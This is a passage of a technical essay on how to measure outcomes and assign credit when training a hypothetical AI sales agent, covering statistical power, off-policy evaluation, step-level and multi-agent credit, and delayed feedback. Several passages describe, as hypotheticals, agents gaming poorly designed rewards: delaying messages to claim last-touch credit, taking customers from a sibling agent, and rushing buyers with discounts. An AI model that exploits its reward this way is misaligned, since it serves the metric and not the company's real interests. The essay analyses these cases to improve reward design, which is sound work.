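Lewis and Rao also give an example of how much targeting can outweigh such a small effect. An ad costs half a cent to show and each extra sale earns $30, so the ad breaks even if it persuades one person in 6,000 to buy. They calculate that if the people who see the ad are already 10% more likely to buy, which they call modest targeting, the selection effect is 600 times the causal effect. That figure is correct only if 10% means ten percentage points, such as a rise from 5% to 15%, which is more than modest. If it means a tenth more than a 5% baseline, the selection effect is still 30 times the causal effect.

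Counting sales over a longer period doesn't necessarily make an ad's effect easier to detect. Each extra week adds random variation in purchases, while the ad's effect usually fades. Lewis and Rao show that once a week's effect falls below roughly half the average of the weeks before it, including that week makes the overall effect harder to detect.

They also warn that their results may not apply to small firms or new products. The sales needed to repay a given advertising bill are a larger percentage of a small firm's revenue, so they are easier to detect. The sales agent's new follow-up rule also has a larger effect relative to the variation in outcomes. The standard deviation is 19 times the effect, compared with 214 times for the typical ad campaign, because changing how a company treats a buyer can matter far more than a few ads. However, the agent has only 200 leads a month, rather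 than millions of customers.

*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that Meta trained on the results of ads to suggest new wording to advertisers. The real goal was purchases, but these were so sparse and noisy that the researchers rewarded the model for clicks instead. In a ten-week experiment on 34,849 advertisers, they compared it with a model trained only to imitate good ads. The click rate was 6.7% higher with the new model, at roughly 3.3% compared with 3.1%. This estimate was 2.2 times its standard error, which only just passes the usual threshold for statistical significance, even though the experiment measured clicks rather than purchases and ran on one of the world's largest advertising platforms.

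### When many leads share the same luck

The formula assumes that leads are independent. If they are not, the effective sample size (the number of independent observations that would provide as much information) can be much smaller than the number of leads.

Suppose the company tosses a coin at the start of each month and applies either the old follow-up rule or the new one to all of that month's leads. Something similar happens if developers update an agent monthly and compare the results of successive versions. All 200 leads in a month face the same economy, the same price list and the same rivals, so their outcomes tend to rise and fall together. Let m be the number of leads in a month and ρ the correlation between the outcomes of any two of them. The variance of the month's average is then

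(σ²/m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

The term in the second bracket, the design effect, multiplies the number of leads the experiment needs. With m = 200 and ρ = 0.01, it is 2.99, so the company would need about 17,700 leads per arm instead of 5,900, and the experiment would take nearly fifteen years.

Even a correlation of 0.01 matters, because it corresponds to an underlying closing rate that typically varies by about 4 points from month to month, twice the effect the company hopes to find. Handling more leads each month would not help much. If m is the number of leads in a month and ρ is the correlation, the month's effective sample size is m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), which can never exceed 1/ρ, or 100 in this case.

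Experiments that assign whole regions have a similar weakness. eBay switched off some of its search ads in randomly chosen areas, in an experiment that Lewis and Rao value at tens of millions of dollars. The ads appeared to raise total sales by 0.44%, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.77% to 1.66%. The best estimate was a loss of 68% of the ad spending, but the interval was too wide to rule out a profit. Lewis, Rao and Reiley (2015) say in *Measuring the Effects of Advertising* that experiments limited to comparing times or places have severely limited power.

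The sales company can avoid most of this by randomising leads within each month, so that a boom lifts both arms alike. The original 5,900 leads per arm would then be enough, or slightly more than enough. Randomising within the month doesn't help if the effect changes from month to month. If the new rule works only when buyers have money to spend, an experiment run in a good month will overstate the effect in a bad one, however many leads it includes. The leads' outcomes also remain linked if the leads compete for the same few engineers.

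### When a few large deals dominate

So far each deal has counted as a yes or a no, but the company presumably cares about revenue. Suppose 99 out of every 100 deals are worth $10,000 and one is worth $1 million. The company closes about 35 deals a month, so it wins a million-dollar deal about once every three months, and these deals bring in half its revenue. The standard deviation of revenue per lead is now about 12 times the mean.

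If the new rule raises the chance of closing every kind of deal by the same proportion, from 17.5% to 19.5% overall, revenue rises by about $400 per lead. Detecting that increase takes about 184,000 leads per arm, 31 times as many as before, and would take the company 150 years. The result would depend largely on which arm happened to contain more million-dollar buyers.

Statisticians call such outcomes heavy-tailed, and companies that run many experiments often encounter them. *Measuring Average Treatment Effect from Heavy-tailed Data* (2019) finds this pattern in customer spending, where the largest purchases strongly influence the average. *Semiparametric Estimation of Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2021) notes that even online experiments with millions of people can give confidence intervals that include zero when the effect is large enough to matter. In such cases, comparing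 the ranks of outcomes instead of their averages may show that an action had some effect, but not how much money it made.

One remedy is to cap the largest values. If the company counted every deal above $50,000 as $50,000, it would need only about 7,000 leads per arm. But it would no longer be measuring revenue. An agent trained on the capped figures would treat a million-dollar deal as worth five ordinary deals rather than a hundred, and might neglect the largest buyers. *Meta-Analysis of Randomized Experiments with Applications to Heavy-Tailed Response Data* (2021) argues that heavy-tailed data need aggressive capping or down-weighting despite the bias either can introduce, because the estimate is otherwise too noisy.

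The choice of method can also change the conclusion. *Scalable semiparametric inference for the means of heavy-tailed distributions* (2016) re-analyses four eBay experiments using a statistical model of the largest purchases. In two of them, using the model changed whether the effect looked significant. Estimates that relied on capping could change rapidly with the level of the cap.

None of this arises if every sale is worth about the same, as with a fixed-price subscription. Lewis and colleagues likewise make an exception for companies that sell a single product directly to the customer. In these cases the yes-or-no formula is enough, although rare sales still require a large sample.

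### When old records have to judge a new policy

Because new experiments take so long, developers would like to evaluate a new policy using deals that have already closed or failed. Importance weighting does this by giving more weight to past cases in which the agent acted as the new policy probably would. Each case's weight is the probability of the logged action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one.

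For example, the agent's developers may want to estimate the closing rate if it gave demonstrations to 50% of weak leads instead of 20%. Each weak lead that got a demonstration counts 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times, and each one that didn't counts 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 times. If the recorded probabilities are right and nothing is confounded, the weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the closing rate under the new policy.

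The estimate now depends heavily on the cases with large weights. Karampatziakis, Kochman and colleagues (2019), in *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot*, measure the loss of information with a standard formula for the effective sample size:

effective n = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

For the company's 500 weak leads this gives 320.

The loss can be much worse. Karampatziakis and colleagues, who worked on Microsoft's customer-support bot, consider a bot with 20 possible actions that takes its preferred one 90% of the time and otherwise picks at random from all 20. Each of the other 19 actions appears in only 0.5% of cases. If a new policy would choose a different action half the time, each record in which the bot happened to take that action has a weight of 200, and the log's effective size is about 1% of its actual size.

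When a trajectory has several steps, its weight is the product of the ratios at every step, because the new policy would have had to take the whole sequence of actions. The ratio at each step averages 1 under the old policy, so the log's effective size is roughly the number of trajectories divided by the mean squared weight. Suppose the mean squared ratio is 1.1 at every step, whatever happened earlier. This is a fairly small change of policy, such as choosing between two actions with probabilities of 66% and 34% instead of 50% each. Over 50 steps, the mean squared weight is 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, so 10,000 trajectories have an effective size of about 85. Over 100 steps, their effective size is no more than one.

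This is the "curse of horizon", where the horizon is the number of decisions in a trajectory. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Guo, Thomas and Brunskill, 2017) proves that the number of trajectories needed can double with each additional decision. Some methods use fewer ratios by weighting each reward only by the actions that came before it. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) shows that this reduces the variance only under certain conditions. This weighting doesn't help with a sale whose only reward comes at the end, because every action came before that reward.

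The curse is partly due to the method. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) gives an example in which a moderately large set of random actions contains enough information to evaluate any policy, yet importance weighting still fails. In a small problem, an analyst could use records of those actions to learn how each action changes the situation, and then calculate how a new policy would do. But according to *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025), when there are very many possible situations, no method can avoid the exponential growth in general without further assumptions. Conversations with buyers surely involve that many situations. A common assumption is that the recorded situation contains everything relevant to what happens next, but Guo and colleagues warn that methods relying on this assumption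 become biased when it is false.

Reweighting works much better if the new policy changes only a few steps. The ratio is 1 wherever the two policies agree, so only the changed steps affect the weight. If 3 of the 50 steps change, each with a mean squared ratio of 1.1, the 10,000 trajectories still have an effective sample size of about 7,500. Developers can also train the new policy to stay close to the old one. Karampatziakis and colleagues found that this could increase the effective sample size fivefold with little effect on the average reward. They also avoided long products of ratios by training one decision at a time and treating the rest of the conversation as part of the environment. This method can evaluate a change to one decision, but not a strategy that changes many decisions together.

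The developers wouldn't need weights if they ran the new policy and waited for its results. But deals take six months to resolve, so if they update the sales agent every month, its latest outcomes will always come from a policy about six versions old. The more the agent changes in that time, the less the developers can learn about its current policy from those outcomes.

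## Dividing one outcome among many steps and many actors

So far the sales agent has made one choice per lead. An agent that handles a whole sale might take 50 actions, from the opening email to the final contract, and the company sees a single result at the end. Salespeople and managers also work on the same deal. Even with plenty of deals and no confounding, the company still has to work out how much each step and participant changed the result.

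### One reward for every step

Developers commonly train agents by estimating the policy gradient, which is the direction in which to adjust a model's parameters so that its average reward rises. The simplest estimate from one trajectory is

Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | hₜ) × (R − b).

Here hₜ is everything the agent has seen before step t, and π(aₜ | hₜ) is the probability its policy gave the action it took. ∇log π(aₜ | hₜ) is the adjustment that would make this action more likely. R is the final reward, and b is a baseline, a guess at the reward that doesn't depend on the action. Training makes every action in the trajectory more likely if the deal does better than the baseline, and less likely if it does worse. R − b is the same at every step, so the email that persuaded the buyer gets the same credit as the calendar invitation that followed it.

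Over enough deals these errors cancel. If the wording of the invitation makes no difference, its credits average out to zero. The average is also free of confounding, as long as the agent draws each action at random from its policy's probabilities and nobody overrules it.

Crediting every step with the final outcome adds noise. Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin at each step to choose between actions A and B, and only the first choice affects the chance of a sale: A makes it 55% and B makes it 45%. Each step's credit is the outcome (1 for a sale, 0 for none) minus a baseline of 0.5, multiplied by +1 for A or −1 for B. Averaged over 100 trajectories, the credit should be 0.05 for the first step and zero for every later step, each with a typical error of about 0.05. In a task with one step, the signal and the error are the same size. In a task with 100 steps, the errors combine to √100 × 0.05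 = 0.5, ten times the signal. The agent would need 100 times as many trajectories to restore the original ratio.

Zhang gives the same hundredfold figure for a task of 100 turns, but says later in his survey that no fixed rule links noise to length. The noise also depends on the baseline and on how the adjustments at different steps overlap in the model's parameters. Long tasks are common. In one software-repair setup he cites, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). In RAGEN, an experiment he describes, agents trained on one final reward began repeating the same safe actions.

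### Sharper credit for each step

A better baseline removes some of the noise. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method, the model attempts the same task several times, and the baseline is the average reward across those attempts. Solving a task that the model almost always solves therefore gets little credit. This corrects for differences in difficulty between tasks, but every step of an attempt still gets the same credit. GRPO also requires several attempts at the same task, and a sale cannot be rerun with the same buyer, so the sales company would have to predict each lead's chance of closing from other leads.

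A learned value function, or critic, predicts the final outcome at every step, and each step's credit is the change in that prediction. If the critic puts the chance of a sale at 20% before a product demonstration and 26% afterwards, the demonstration gets a credit of 6 percentage points. These credits are much less noisy than the final result, provided the predictions are accurate. But if customers with approved budgets are more likely to get demonstrations and to buy, a critic trained on records that omit the budgets will credit demonstrations with the budgets' effect.

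Developers can reduce this problem by giving the critic information that the agent lacked. Zhang describes SWEET-RL, in which the critic sees the correct answer during training but the agent does not. A sales company that later learns when a buyer's budget was approved could give the critic that date, as long as the agent's actions didn't influence the approval.

Another way to cut noise is to train on fewer steps. CARL updates the model only at steps where it was unsure which action to take. According to Zhang, it matched the performance of full training with 72% fewer updates. He warns that the model's uncertainty about an action doesn't measure the action's influence. An agent could be unsure how to word a calendar invitation that doesn't affect the outcome, or confident in a demonstration that loses deals.

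Hindsight methods start from the result and look back. They ask whether an action is more common among successes than it was to begin with. By Bayes' rule,

P(action | history, success) / P(action | history) = P(success | history, action) / P(success | history).

A ratio above 1 means that success is more likely after the action than it was before the agent chose. A harmful action can still have a ratio above 1, as the demonstrations described earlier do. Half of all leads got a demonstration, but 69% of the deals that closed (112 of 162) had included one. The ratio is 1.38, so a hindsight method would reward the demonstrations. When calculated separately by lead strength, the ratio is 0.98 for strong leads and 0.83 for weak ones, which correctly counts against the demonstrations. The method therefore gives the right answer only if the history includes the strength of the lead.

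Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use the language model itself to estimate the ratio. They give the model the successful final result and measure the probability it then assigns to each action it took. They divide by the average score of all the actions in that trajectory rather than by the action's original probability, which is hard to calculate for free text. They then add this credit for each step to the usual GRPO credit for the whole attempt.

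With a 7-billion-parameter model, the method had a success rate of 73.8% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, compared with 66.1% for GRPO. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks described in text, it had a success rate of 91.4%, compared with 77.6% for GRPO. These gains are large, but they don't establish that the credits measure causal influence. An action that the model would almost always take can score highly under this formula even if success didn't depend on it.

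*GraphHCA* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) estimates the hindsight ratio without querying the model. It assumes that the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state, so the ratio equals the chance of success from the new state divided by the chance from the old one. If an agent looking for a key succeeds 25% of the time from the kitchen and 50% of the time after opening the left-hand drawer, opening that drawer has a ratio of 2. To estimate these chances, *GraphHCA* pools many attempts at a task into one map, merging identical states. On ALFWorld, it beat GRPO by up to 24.6 percentage points and the best of the other step-level methods by up to 4.7.

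The map depends on different attempts passing through the same states. When only one attempt reaches a state, the method gives no separate credit to the step taken there. This would happen at nearly every step of a sale, since no two conversations with buyers are identical. The method would then do little more than GRPO.

### Running both actions from the same state

Zhang's Proposition 1 sets out when a comparison identifies the effect of a single step. The developer saves the complete state just before the step, runs the task to the end with the agent's action, then restores the state and does the same with an alternative action. Both runs must use the same stopping point, scoring, rules for randomness and policy for later steps. The average difference in reward over many such pairs is then an unbiased estimate of the action's effect compared with that alternative.

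For example, suppose a coding agent chooses between two edits at step 12. The developer runs the agent to the end 20 times from each edit, and the tests pass 14 times with one and 9 times with the other. The estimated effect is 25 percentage points, with a standard error of about 15 points, so the difference could be luck. Detecting an effect of this size reliably takes about 60 runs of each edit, by the formula in the last section. A company can do that in an afternoon if each run takes a few minutes.

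The saved state has to include files, databases and half-finished processes as well as the text of the conversation, because they can all affect what happens next. Even feeding a language model the same text again doesn't perfectly restore its internal state, so Zhang recommends repeating identical runs to see how much they differ. The effect of a step also depends on the policy used for later steps.

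VinePPO, another method in Zhang's survey, does something similar for mathematics. It stops partway through a solution, has the model finish it several times, and uses the share of correct answers as the value of that point. VinePPO beat the same training method with a learned critic on two sets of maths problems, but it requires the model to write many extra endings.

Because a real customer cannot be reset, the nearest substitute is a simulated buyer, played by a language model, which the developer can restore as often as needed. The developer could then use Proposition 1 to identify a demonstration's effect on the simulated buyer, but only real sales could show whether real buyers respond the same way. Zhang ranks comparisons from a restored state as the best evidence for credit, followed by comparisons in logged data under stated assumptions, a model's account of what would have happened,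 and plain predictions.

A simulator also makes it possible to separate skill from luck. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) replays each trajectory with some actions replaced. Wherever the replay has the same state and action as the original, it reuses the recorded result, so luck at those steps cancels out when the two are compared. Once the replay departs from the original, the simulator draws new results.

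One test environment, SkillLuck, has 100 steps. The first action leads either to a branch where the final action decides the reward or to one where a coin toss decides it. When rewards had no added noise, several older methods did as well as the new one or better. When the researchers added noise with a standard deviation of 3 to every reward, against a prize of 1, the new method beat all the others. It also did best in a task where the agent must choose correctly at every step and resist small immediate rewards. The older methods failed at this task by the time the chain reached 15 steps. However, the new method used 16 replays for every real attempt in this task, and it didn't save computation overall.

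The researchers also show that the credit each step gets depends heavily on what the agent's behavior is compared with. In a small maze, an agent picks up a key, opens a door and reaches a goal in 13 steps. If the comparison is with random moves, nearly every step gets similar credit. But if it is with an agent that can navigate but never picks up keys or opens doors, the steps after the door get almost no credit, because that agent would have taken them anyway.

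### When one final reward is enough

Agents can sometimes learn long tasks without dividing credit among the steps. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) trained a model with 14 billion parameters on AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps and about 100 users. The agent writes and runs code over dozens of turns, and tests check whether it has left the apps in the right state. The reward was 1 if every test passed and 0 otherwise, and every step got the same credit. Success on the standard test tasks rose from 22.8% before training to 79.5%. With more turns allowed, the model reached 86.9% and led the public ranking in February 2026.

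The researchers argue that earlier training failed on hard tasks because it made too few attempts at each one. GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail or all succeed. If each of n attempts succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of a mixed group is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If the model solves a task 5% of the time, the chance of at least one success is 34% with 8 attempts and 81% with 32. Training with groups of 8 instead of 32 lowered the test score by 16.4 points, but it also used a quarter as many attempts in total, and *Explore More, Drift Less* has no comparison with equal totals. Giving partial credit for each test passed lowered the score by 1.8 points. The researchers call this difference only suggestive because they trained each version once.

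These results don't contradict those of Tan and Zhu, whose methods beat GRPO in other environments. Step-level credit might have reached the same score on AppWorld with fewer attempts. The AppWorld result does show that when tasks are easy to repeat, repetition can make up for crude credit. The main training run used 259,200 attempts at 90 tasks. The sales company would need 108 years to receive that many leads. It also could not form the groups, because each lead allows only one attempt, and the formula gives zero when n = 1.

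### When a deal needs two contributions

Several participants raise a further problem, because their contributions may not add up. Suppose a $100 deal closes only if the agent gives a demonstration and a salesperson offers a discount. Either one alone would have brought in nothing. Four common rules divide the credit as follows, assuming that the discount came last:

| Rule | Agent | Salesperson | Total |
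|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual credit | $100 | $100 | $200 |
| Last-touch | $0 | $100 | $100 |
| Multi-touch, equal split | $50 | $50 | $100 |
| Shapley value | $50 | $50 | $100 |

A participant's counterfactual credit is the value of the deal minus what it would have been without that participant's action. If a $100 deal depends on two actions, removing either one loses the whole $100, so each gets full credit. Last-touch attribution, a simple rule from marketing, gives all the credit to the last contact before the sale. Multi-touch attribution spreads the credit over all the contacts, using either a fixed rule or a statistical model.

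The Shapley value, from game theory, is the average of what a participant adds over every order in which the participants could join one at a time. Suppose a demonstration and a discount together earn $100, but neither earns anything alone. Whichever comes second adds the full $100, so each averages $50. Shapley values always sum to the total, and a participant who adds nothing in any order gets nothing.

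Each credit correctly measures what the company would lose by dropping that participant, even though the credits sum to $200 for a $100 deal. They mislead only when someone adds them up. Suppose the demonstration and the discount each cost $60. Judged separately, each brings in $100 for $60 and looks worth keeping. Together they cost $120 and bring in only $100, so the company would do better to drop both.

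Counterfactual credit works well for training. Researchers who train teams of agents call it a difference reward, and usually calculate it by replacing one agent's action with a default. The team's result under the default doesn't depend on what that agent chose, so any choice that raises the agent's difference reward raises the team's result by the same amount. An agent credited by last touch, by contrast, could gain by delaying its message until just before the buyer signs.

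Shapley values can hide what matters for a decision. Suppose either the demonstration or the discount would have closed the deal alone. The Shapley values are still $50 each, but the company could drop either one and lose nothing, so the counterfactual credits are correctly zero. Shapley values also depend on how the company counts participants. Suppose instead that the deal needs both steps and the discount needs a manager's approval. If the company counts the manager separately, the agent's share falls from $50 to $33, although its work hasn't changed.

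Shapley values also take a lot of computation. With 20 participants there are more than a million combinations, so methods for training language-model agents estimate the values from a sample. Zhang describes one such method, SHARP, which scored on average 14.1% higher than the other multi-agent methods in its own tests. SHARP combined the Shapley credit with a reward for the team's result and another for using tools well, so the improvement can't be attributed to the Shapley credit alone. Other methods use a language model to estimate how the task would have gone without one agent. Zhang also points out that most of this work gives no credit for sending a teammate a useful message.

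### Dividing a total that is already biased

All four rules require knowing what would have happened under each combination of actions. Companies rarely know this, so they use closing rates from their records instead. Suppose 5% of leads close when they get neither a demonstration nor a discount, 10% when they get either one, and 40% when they get both. The Shapley calculation gives each action 17.5 percentage points, half of the 35-point difference between offering both and offering neither.

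But the agent and the salesperson may both have focused on buyers with approved budgets. If those buyers would have signed anyway, neither action had any effect, and the 35-point difference is entirely selection bias. The Shapley values then divide a gain that neither participant produced. Counterfactual credit has the same problem, since it subtracts 10% from 40% and gives each action 30 points. Last-touch attribution includes no estimate at all of how many buyers would have signed without contact.

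A fairer rule for dividing the gain therefore can't fix a biased estimate of it. The company first has to find out how similar leads fare with a demonstration, a discount, both or neither, which is harder than measuring the effect of one action. If very few leads get only one of the two, the separate effects of demonstrations and discounts will be uncertain even after the company adjusts for budgets.

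### Agents that compete for the same customers

An agent can also gain by taking customers from another agent. Suppose a company runs two sales agents, and 40 buyers a month will sign with one or the other. If neither agent calls early, each gets 20 sales. If one calls a day before the other, it gets 30 and the other gets 10. If both call early, each gets 20 again.

The effect of calling early now has at least three values. If only one agent starts calling early, it gains 10 sales. Comparing the two agents shows a difference of 20, because the other agent loses those 10 sales. If both agents switch, the company gains nothing.

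Statisticians call this interference, and it violates the assumption, mentioned earlier, that an action in one case doesn't affect the outcome in another. With ten agents choosing between two actions, each agent's sales could have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 potential values instead of two. Random assignment doesn't solve this by itself. If a coin toss decided which of the two agents calls early, the measured difference would still be 20.

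If the company trains each agent on its own sales, both will learn to call early, because doing so gains an agent 10 sales whatever the other does. A difference reward based on the company's total sales avoids this, because the total is 40 in every case and calling early earns no credit. The right total depends on who owns the other agent, though. If it belongs to a rival firm, taking 10 sales from it is a real gain for the company, at least until the rival does the same. A developer that sold the same agent to both firms could measure a gain at whichever firm adopted it first, but total sales in the market would not have changed.

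Credit is also harder to assign when several agents learn at the same time, because the credit for one agent's action depends on how the others behaved when it was taken. If a salesperson stops offering discounts, last month's evidence that demonstrations close deals may no longer hold. Few methods for language-model agents account for the effects agents have on one another. Zhang's two readers found a mechanism for this in only 7 of the 42 papers they read in full, although most of the 42 studied a single agent.

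### How firms judge managers

Firms faced these problems with people long before they had AI agents. Economist Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) showed that, in general, no rule that always pays out exactly what a team produces can get everyone to work as hard as they should. Suppose two workers share their output equally, and an extra hour from either adds $100 to it. Each worker receives only $50 of that, so neither will work the hour if they value the effort at $60, even though the hour is worth it. Each would need more than 60% of what the hour adds, but their shares can't total more than 100%.

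His remedy is to let someone outside the team keep the money when output falls short of the target. The firm could pay each worker $100 if total output reaches $200, and nothing otherwise. Either worker would then lose the full $100 by staying idle, so both work. Developers who train AI agents have an easier task, because a reward in training is only a number, while a sales commission has to come out of real revenue. They can give two agents $100 of credit each for the same $100 deal without having to find a second $100.

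*Moral Hazard and Observability* (Holmström, 1979) shows that a measure should affect pay if it reveals something about what the employee did that the other measures don't. A rival's sales can qualify, even though the employee doesn't control them. If a boom lifts sales at every firm, comparing a manager's sales with those of similar firms removes the effect of the boom and gives a clearer view of the manager's work. Subtracting a baseline from an AI agent's reward removes outside effects in the same way. But if managers can affect each other's results, a manager can look better by making a colleague look worse.

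Firms often reward executives for luck that the firms could have excluded when setting pay. In *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?* (2001), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan estimated how much of the change in a firm's performance came from things its chief executive could not control, such as the oil price for oil companies, and then measured how pay responded to that part. Pay rose about as much with lucky gains as with gains in general. Better-governed firms, such as those with a large shareholder on the board, paid less for luck. Bertrand and Mullainathan take this as evidence that some chief executives influence their own pay.

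Another possible explanation is that a boom increases what rival firms would offer a chief executive, so her own firm has to pay more to keep her. Shareholders may also want her to respond well to changes in the oil price, even though she can't control it. But the oil price is about the easiest kind of luck to remove from pay, since it is published every day and no chief executive sets it. The sales company has no such record of a rival's bad week or a buyer's change of mood, so it can't subtract the effect of either from an agent's reward.

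## Outcomes that arrive late, and early measures used in their place

If developers retrain the sales agent every week, they will release about 26 versions of its policy before the first deals close or fail six months later. Each version takes on about 46 new leads, which eventually bring in about eight sales. Several versions may work on the same deal, so a closed deal is weak evidence about any one of them. The market may also have changed by then.

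Developers can shorten the wait by learning from whichever sales come in early, or by replacing the sale with an early measure, such as whether the buyer agrees to a second meeting. Both shortcuts can reward the wrong action.

### Open deals that count as failures

So far every deal has taken about six months. In practice some buyers sign within days and others take most of a year. Suppose that, among leads that eventually buy, the time to close follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 60 days. This means that an eventual buyer who hasn't signed yet is as likely to sign tomorrow as she was on the first day. The share of eventual sales that the company can see when a group of leads is a days old is

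1 − e^(−a/60).

Of the sales that will eventually be signed, 39% are signed by day 30 and 95% by day 180, when the company writes off any lead that is still open. If its database marks every unsigned lead as a failure, the closing rate at day 30 will be 6.9% instead of 17.5%. Statisticians call the open leads censored, because the company knows only that the sale, if there is one, will come later than today.

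This distorts comparisons mainly when it lowers the figures for some actions by a larger proportion than for others. Suppose the agent starts sending a simpler contract that cuts the mean time to close from 60 days to 40 but doesn't change anyone's decision to buy. At day 30 the company can see 53% of the eventual sales, so the measured closing rate is 9.2%, and the new contract seems to have raised sales by a third. By day 180 the false gain has shrunk to 4%, but an agent trained on 30-day records will already have learned to hurry buyers who would have signed anyway, and might offer them discounts to sign sooner.

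Counting open leads as failures also makes anything new look worse than it is. When a version of the agent has been running for 30 days, its leads are 15 days old on average, and only 21% of their eventual sales are visible. Its closing rate would be 3.7%, compared with about 17% for an identical version whose leads are all more than six months old. Leaving out the open leads would instead overstate the closing rate, at 100%, because the company records a failure only after six months and so every lead with a result by day 30 is a sale.

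### Modelling the delay

Online advertisers have the same problem, because a purchase can follow a click by weeks. Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, deals with it by fitting two models together. One predicts p, the chance that a case ever ends in a purchase. The other predicts λ, the daily rate at which eventual buyers buy, which is 1/60 in the example. A lead that signs after d days has a likelihood of

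p × λe^(−λd),

and a lead that is still open at age a has a likelihood of

(1 − p) + p × e^(−λa).

The last expression is the chance that the buyer will never sign plus the chance that she will sign later. Training fits p and λ to make the whole set of records as likely as possible.

The model therefore lowers an open lead's estimated chance of closing as the lead ages. With p at 17.5% and a mean delay of 60 days, a lead that is still open after one day has a 17% chance of closing eventually, so the one-day wait is almost no evidence of failure. The chance falls to 11% at day 30 and 1% at day 180.

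In the contract example, the correction is to divide each closing rate by the share of sales that should be visible by then. Dividing 6.9% by 0.39 and 9.2% by 0.53 gives about 17.5% for both contracts, so the false gain disappears. This works only if the delay in the model depends on the action. If the model uses the same delay for both contracts, both rates are divided by the same number and the false gain remains.

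At first, it is hard to tell a faster action from a better one. For example, a contract that eventually closes half as many leads as the original, but twice as quickly, has a closing rate of 1.34% after five days, compared with 1.40% for the original. That difference is too small to detect in an experiment of this size. It becomes clear only when sales under the quicker contract begin to slow.

This may be one reason Chapelle's model can work poorly on young data. Safari, Altman and Loughin (2017), in *Display advertising*, tested it on two months of clicks released by the advertising company Criteo. The fitting procedure had trouble converging in the first two weeks, when there were few purchases for the number of parameters. Their own method first fits an ordinary model that counts open cases as failures, then estimates the delay separately and uses that estimate to remove the bias. It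 predicted purchases better and ran about 21 times faster.

Others correct the training data. Yasui and Fujita (2020), in *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback*, weight each case so that the early records resemble the final ones. For 30-day-old leads in the example, each visible sale would count about 2.5 times, to stand in for sales still to come, and each open lead would count 0.89 times. *MTL-MHOL* (2026) explains that developers can estimate such weights by labeling cases as they looked on an earlier date and checking which labels have changed since.

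Real delays rarely follow an exponential distribution. In *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback*, Badanidiyuru Varadaraja, Evdokimov and colleagues (2021) report that delays differ between advertisers, have long tails and change over time. *Delayed Feedback Modeling for Post-Click Gross Merchandise Volume Prediction* (2026) notes that nearly all earlier work predicts whether a customer buys and ignores how much she spends. Revenue adds another difficulty, because early figures will leave out million-dollar deals if these take longer to negotiate than small ones.

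Safari and colleagues also assume that the true chance of a purchase stays fixed over time and that a purchase is never undone. Both assumptions are doubtful for business sales, because markets change and buyers cancel contracts.

Even if the company knows the delay exactly, using only the closing rate at day 30 means it needs nearly three times as many leads to estimate the final closing rate as precisely as it could after all the outcomes are in. A delay model also can't help when there are no early outcomes to correct. For example, a funder may announce all its decisions on one day.

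### Predicting the late outcome from early ones

When no outcomes have arrived, the developers can still predict them. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) show in *The Surrogate Index* how to combine several early measurements into an estimate of an action's effect on a late outcome. The method uses data from an experiment too recent to have late outcomes, along with older records that contain both the early measures and the late outcome. The older records do not need to show who received which action.

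Let S stand for the early measures (the surrogates), X for what the company knew about the lead beforehand, and Y for the sale. The older records give the surrogate index, which is the average outcome for cases with given values of S and X:

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x].

The analyst calculates this prediction for every lead in the experiment and compares the averages in the two arms. If chance decided which leads got the action (A = 1), the estimated effect is

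E[μ(S, X) | A = 1] − E[μ(S, X) | A = 0].

For example, the company's old records might show that 40% of leads close if the buyer holds a second meeting within a month, and 10% close otherwise. In an experiment, 25% of leads reach a second meeting under the old follow-up rule and 35% under a new one. The index predicts closing rates of 17.5% and 20.5%, so the new rule seems to raise the closing rate by 3 percentage points. The company has this estimate after one month instead of six.

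The index also needs far fewer leads. By the formula used earlier, detecting a 3-point gain in actual sales takes about 2,600 leads per arm, or more than two years' supply. The index takes about 300 per arm, which the company can collect in three months. It needs fewer because it varies less from lead to lead. Its predictions range only from 10% to 40%, whereas a real lead either closes or doesn't, and they exclude the effect of chance events between the meeting and the signature.

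These savings depend on three assumptions. Unconfoundedness, which a randomised experiment guarantees, makes the comparison of early measures fair. Surrogacy means leads with the same early measures and background have the same chance of closing, whichever action they received. Comparability means the early measures predict the outcome in the experiment just as they did in the older records.

Surrogacy fails if the action affects the sale in a way that bypasses the early measures. A discount, for instance, might win over buyers who never hold a second meeting. It also fails if something unrecorded affects both the early measure and the sale. Buyers with approved budgets, for example, may hold more meetings and sign more contracts. If so, a meeting with a buyer who has no budget won't be worth the 30 points estimated from the records.

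Athey and colleagues calculate that if closing rates for leads with the same early measures can differ by up to c points depending on the action, the estimate can be wrong by up to c points. With a predicted gain of 3 points, the company can therefore be certain that the action raises the closing rate only if it can rule out a hidden harm of 3 points or more. It cannot do so from the experiment and the old records, because neither contains the action, the early measures and the outcome together.

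Using several early measures makes surrogacy more plausible. A school programme might raise earnings by improving mathematics, language and social skills, and an analyst who used only mathematics scores would miss any effect on earnings through language and social skills.

The need for comparability brings back the delay the index was meant to avoid. The company can learn how meetings relate to sales only from leads that have already closed or failed, so it always predicts today's sales using data from a market at least six months old.

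### A nine-year result from eighteen months of data

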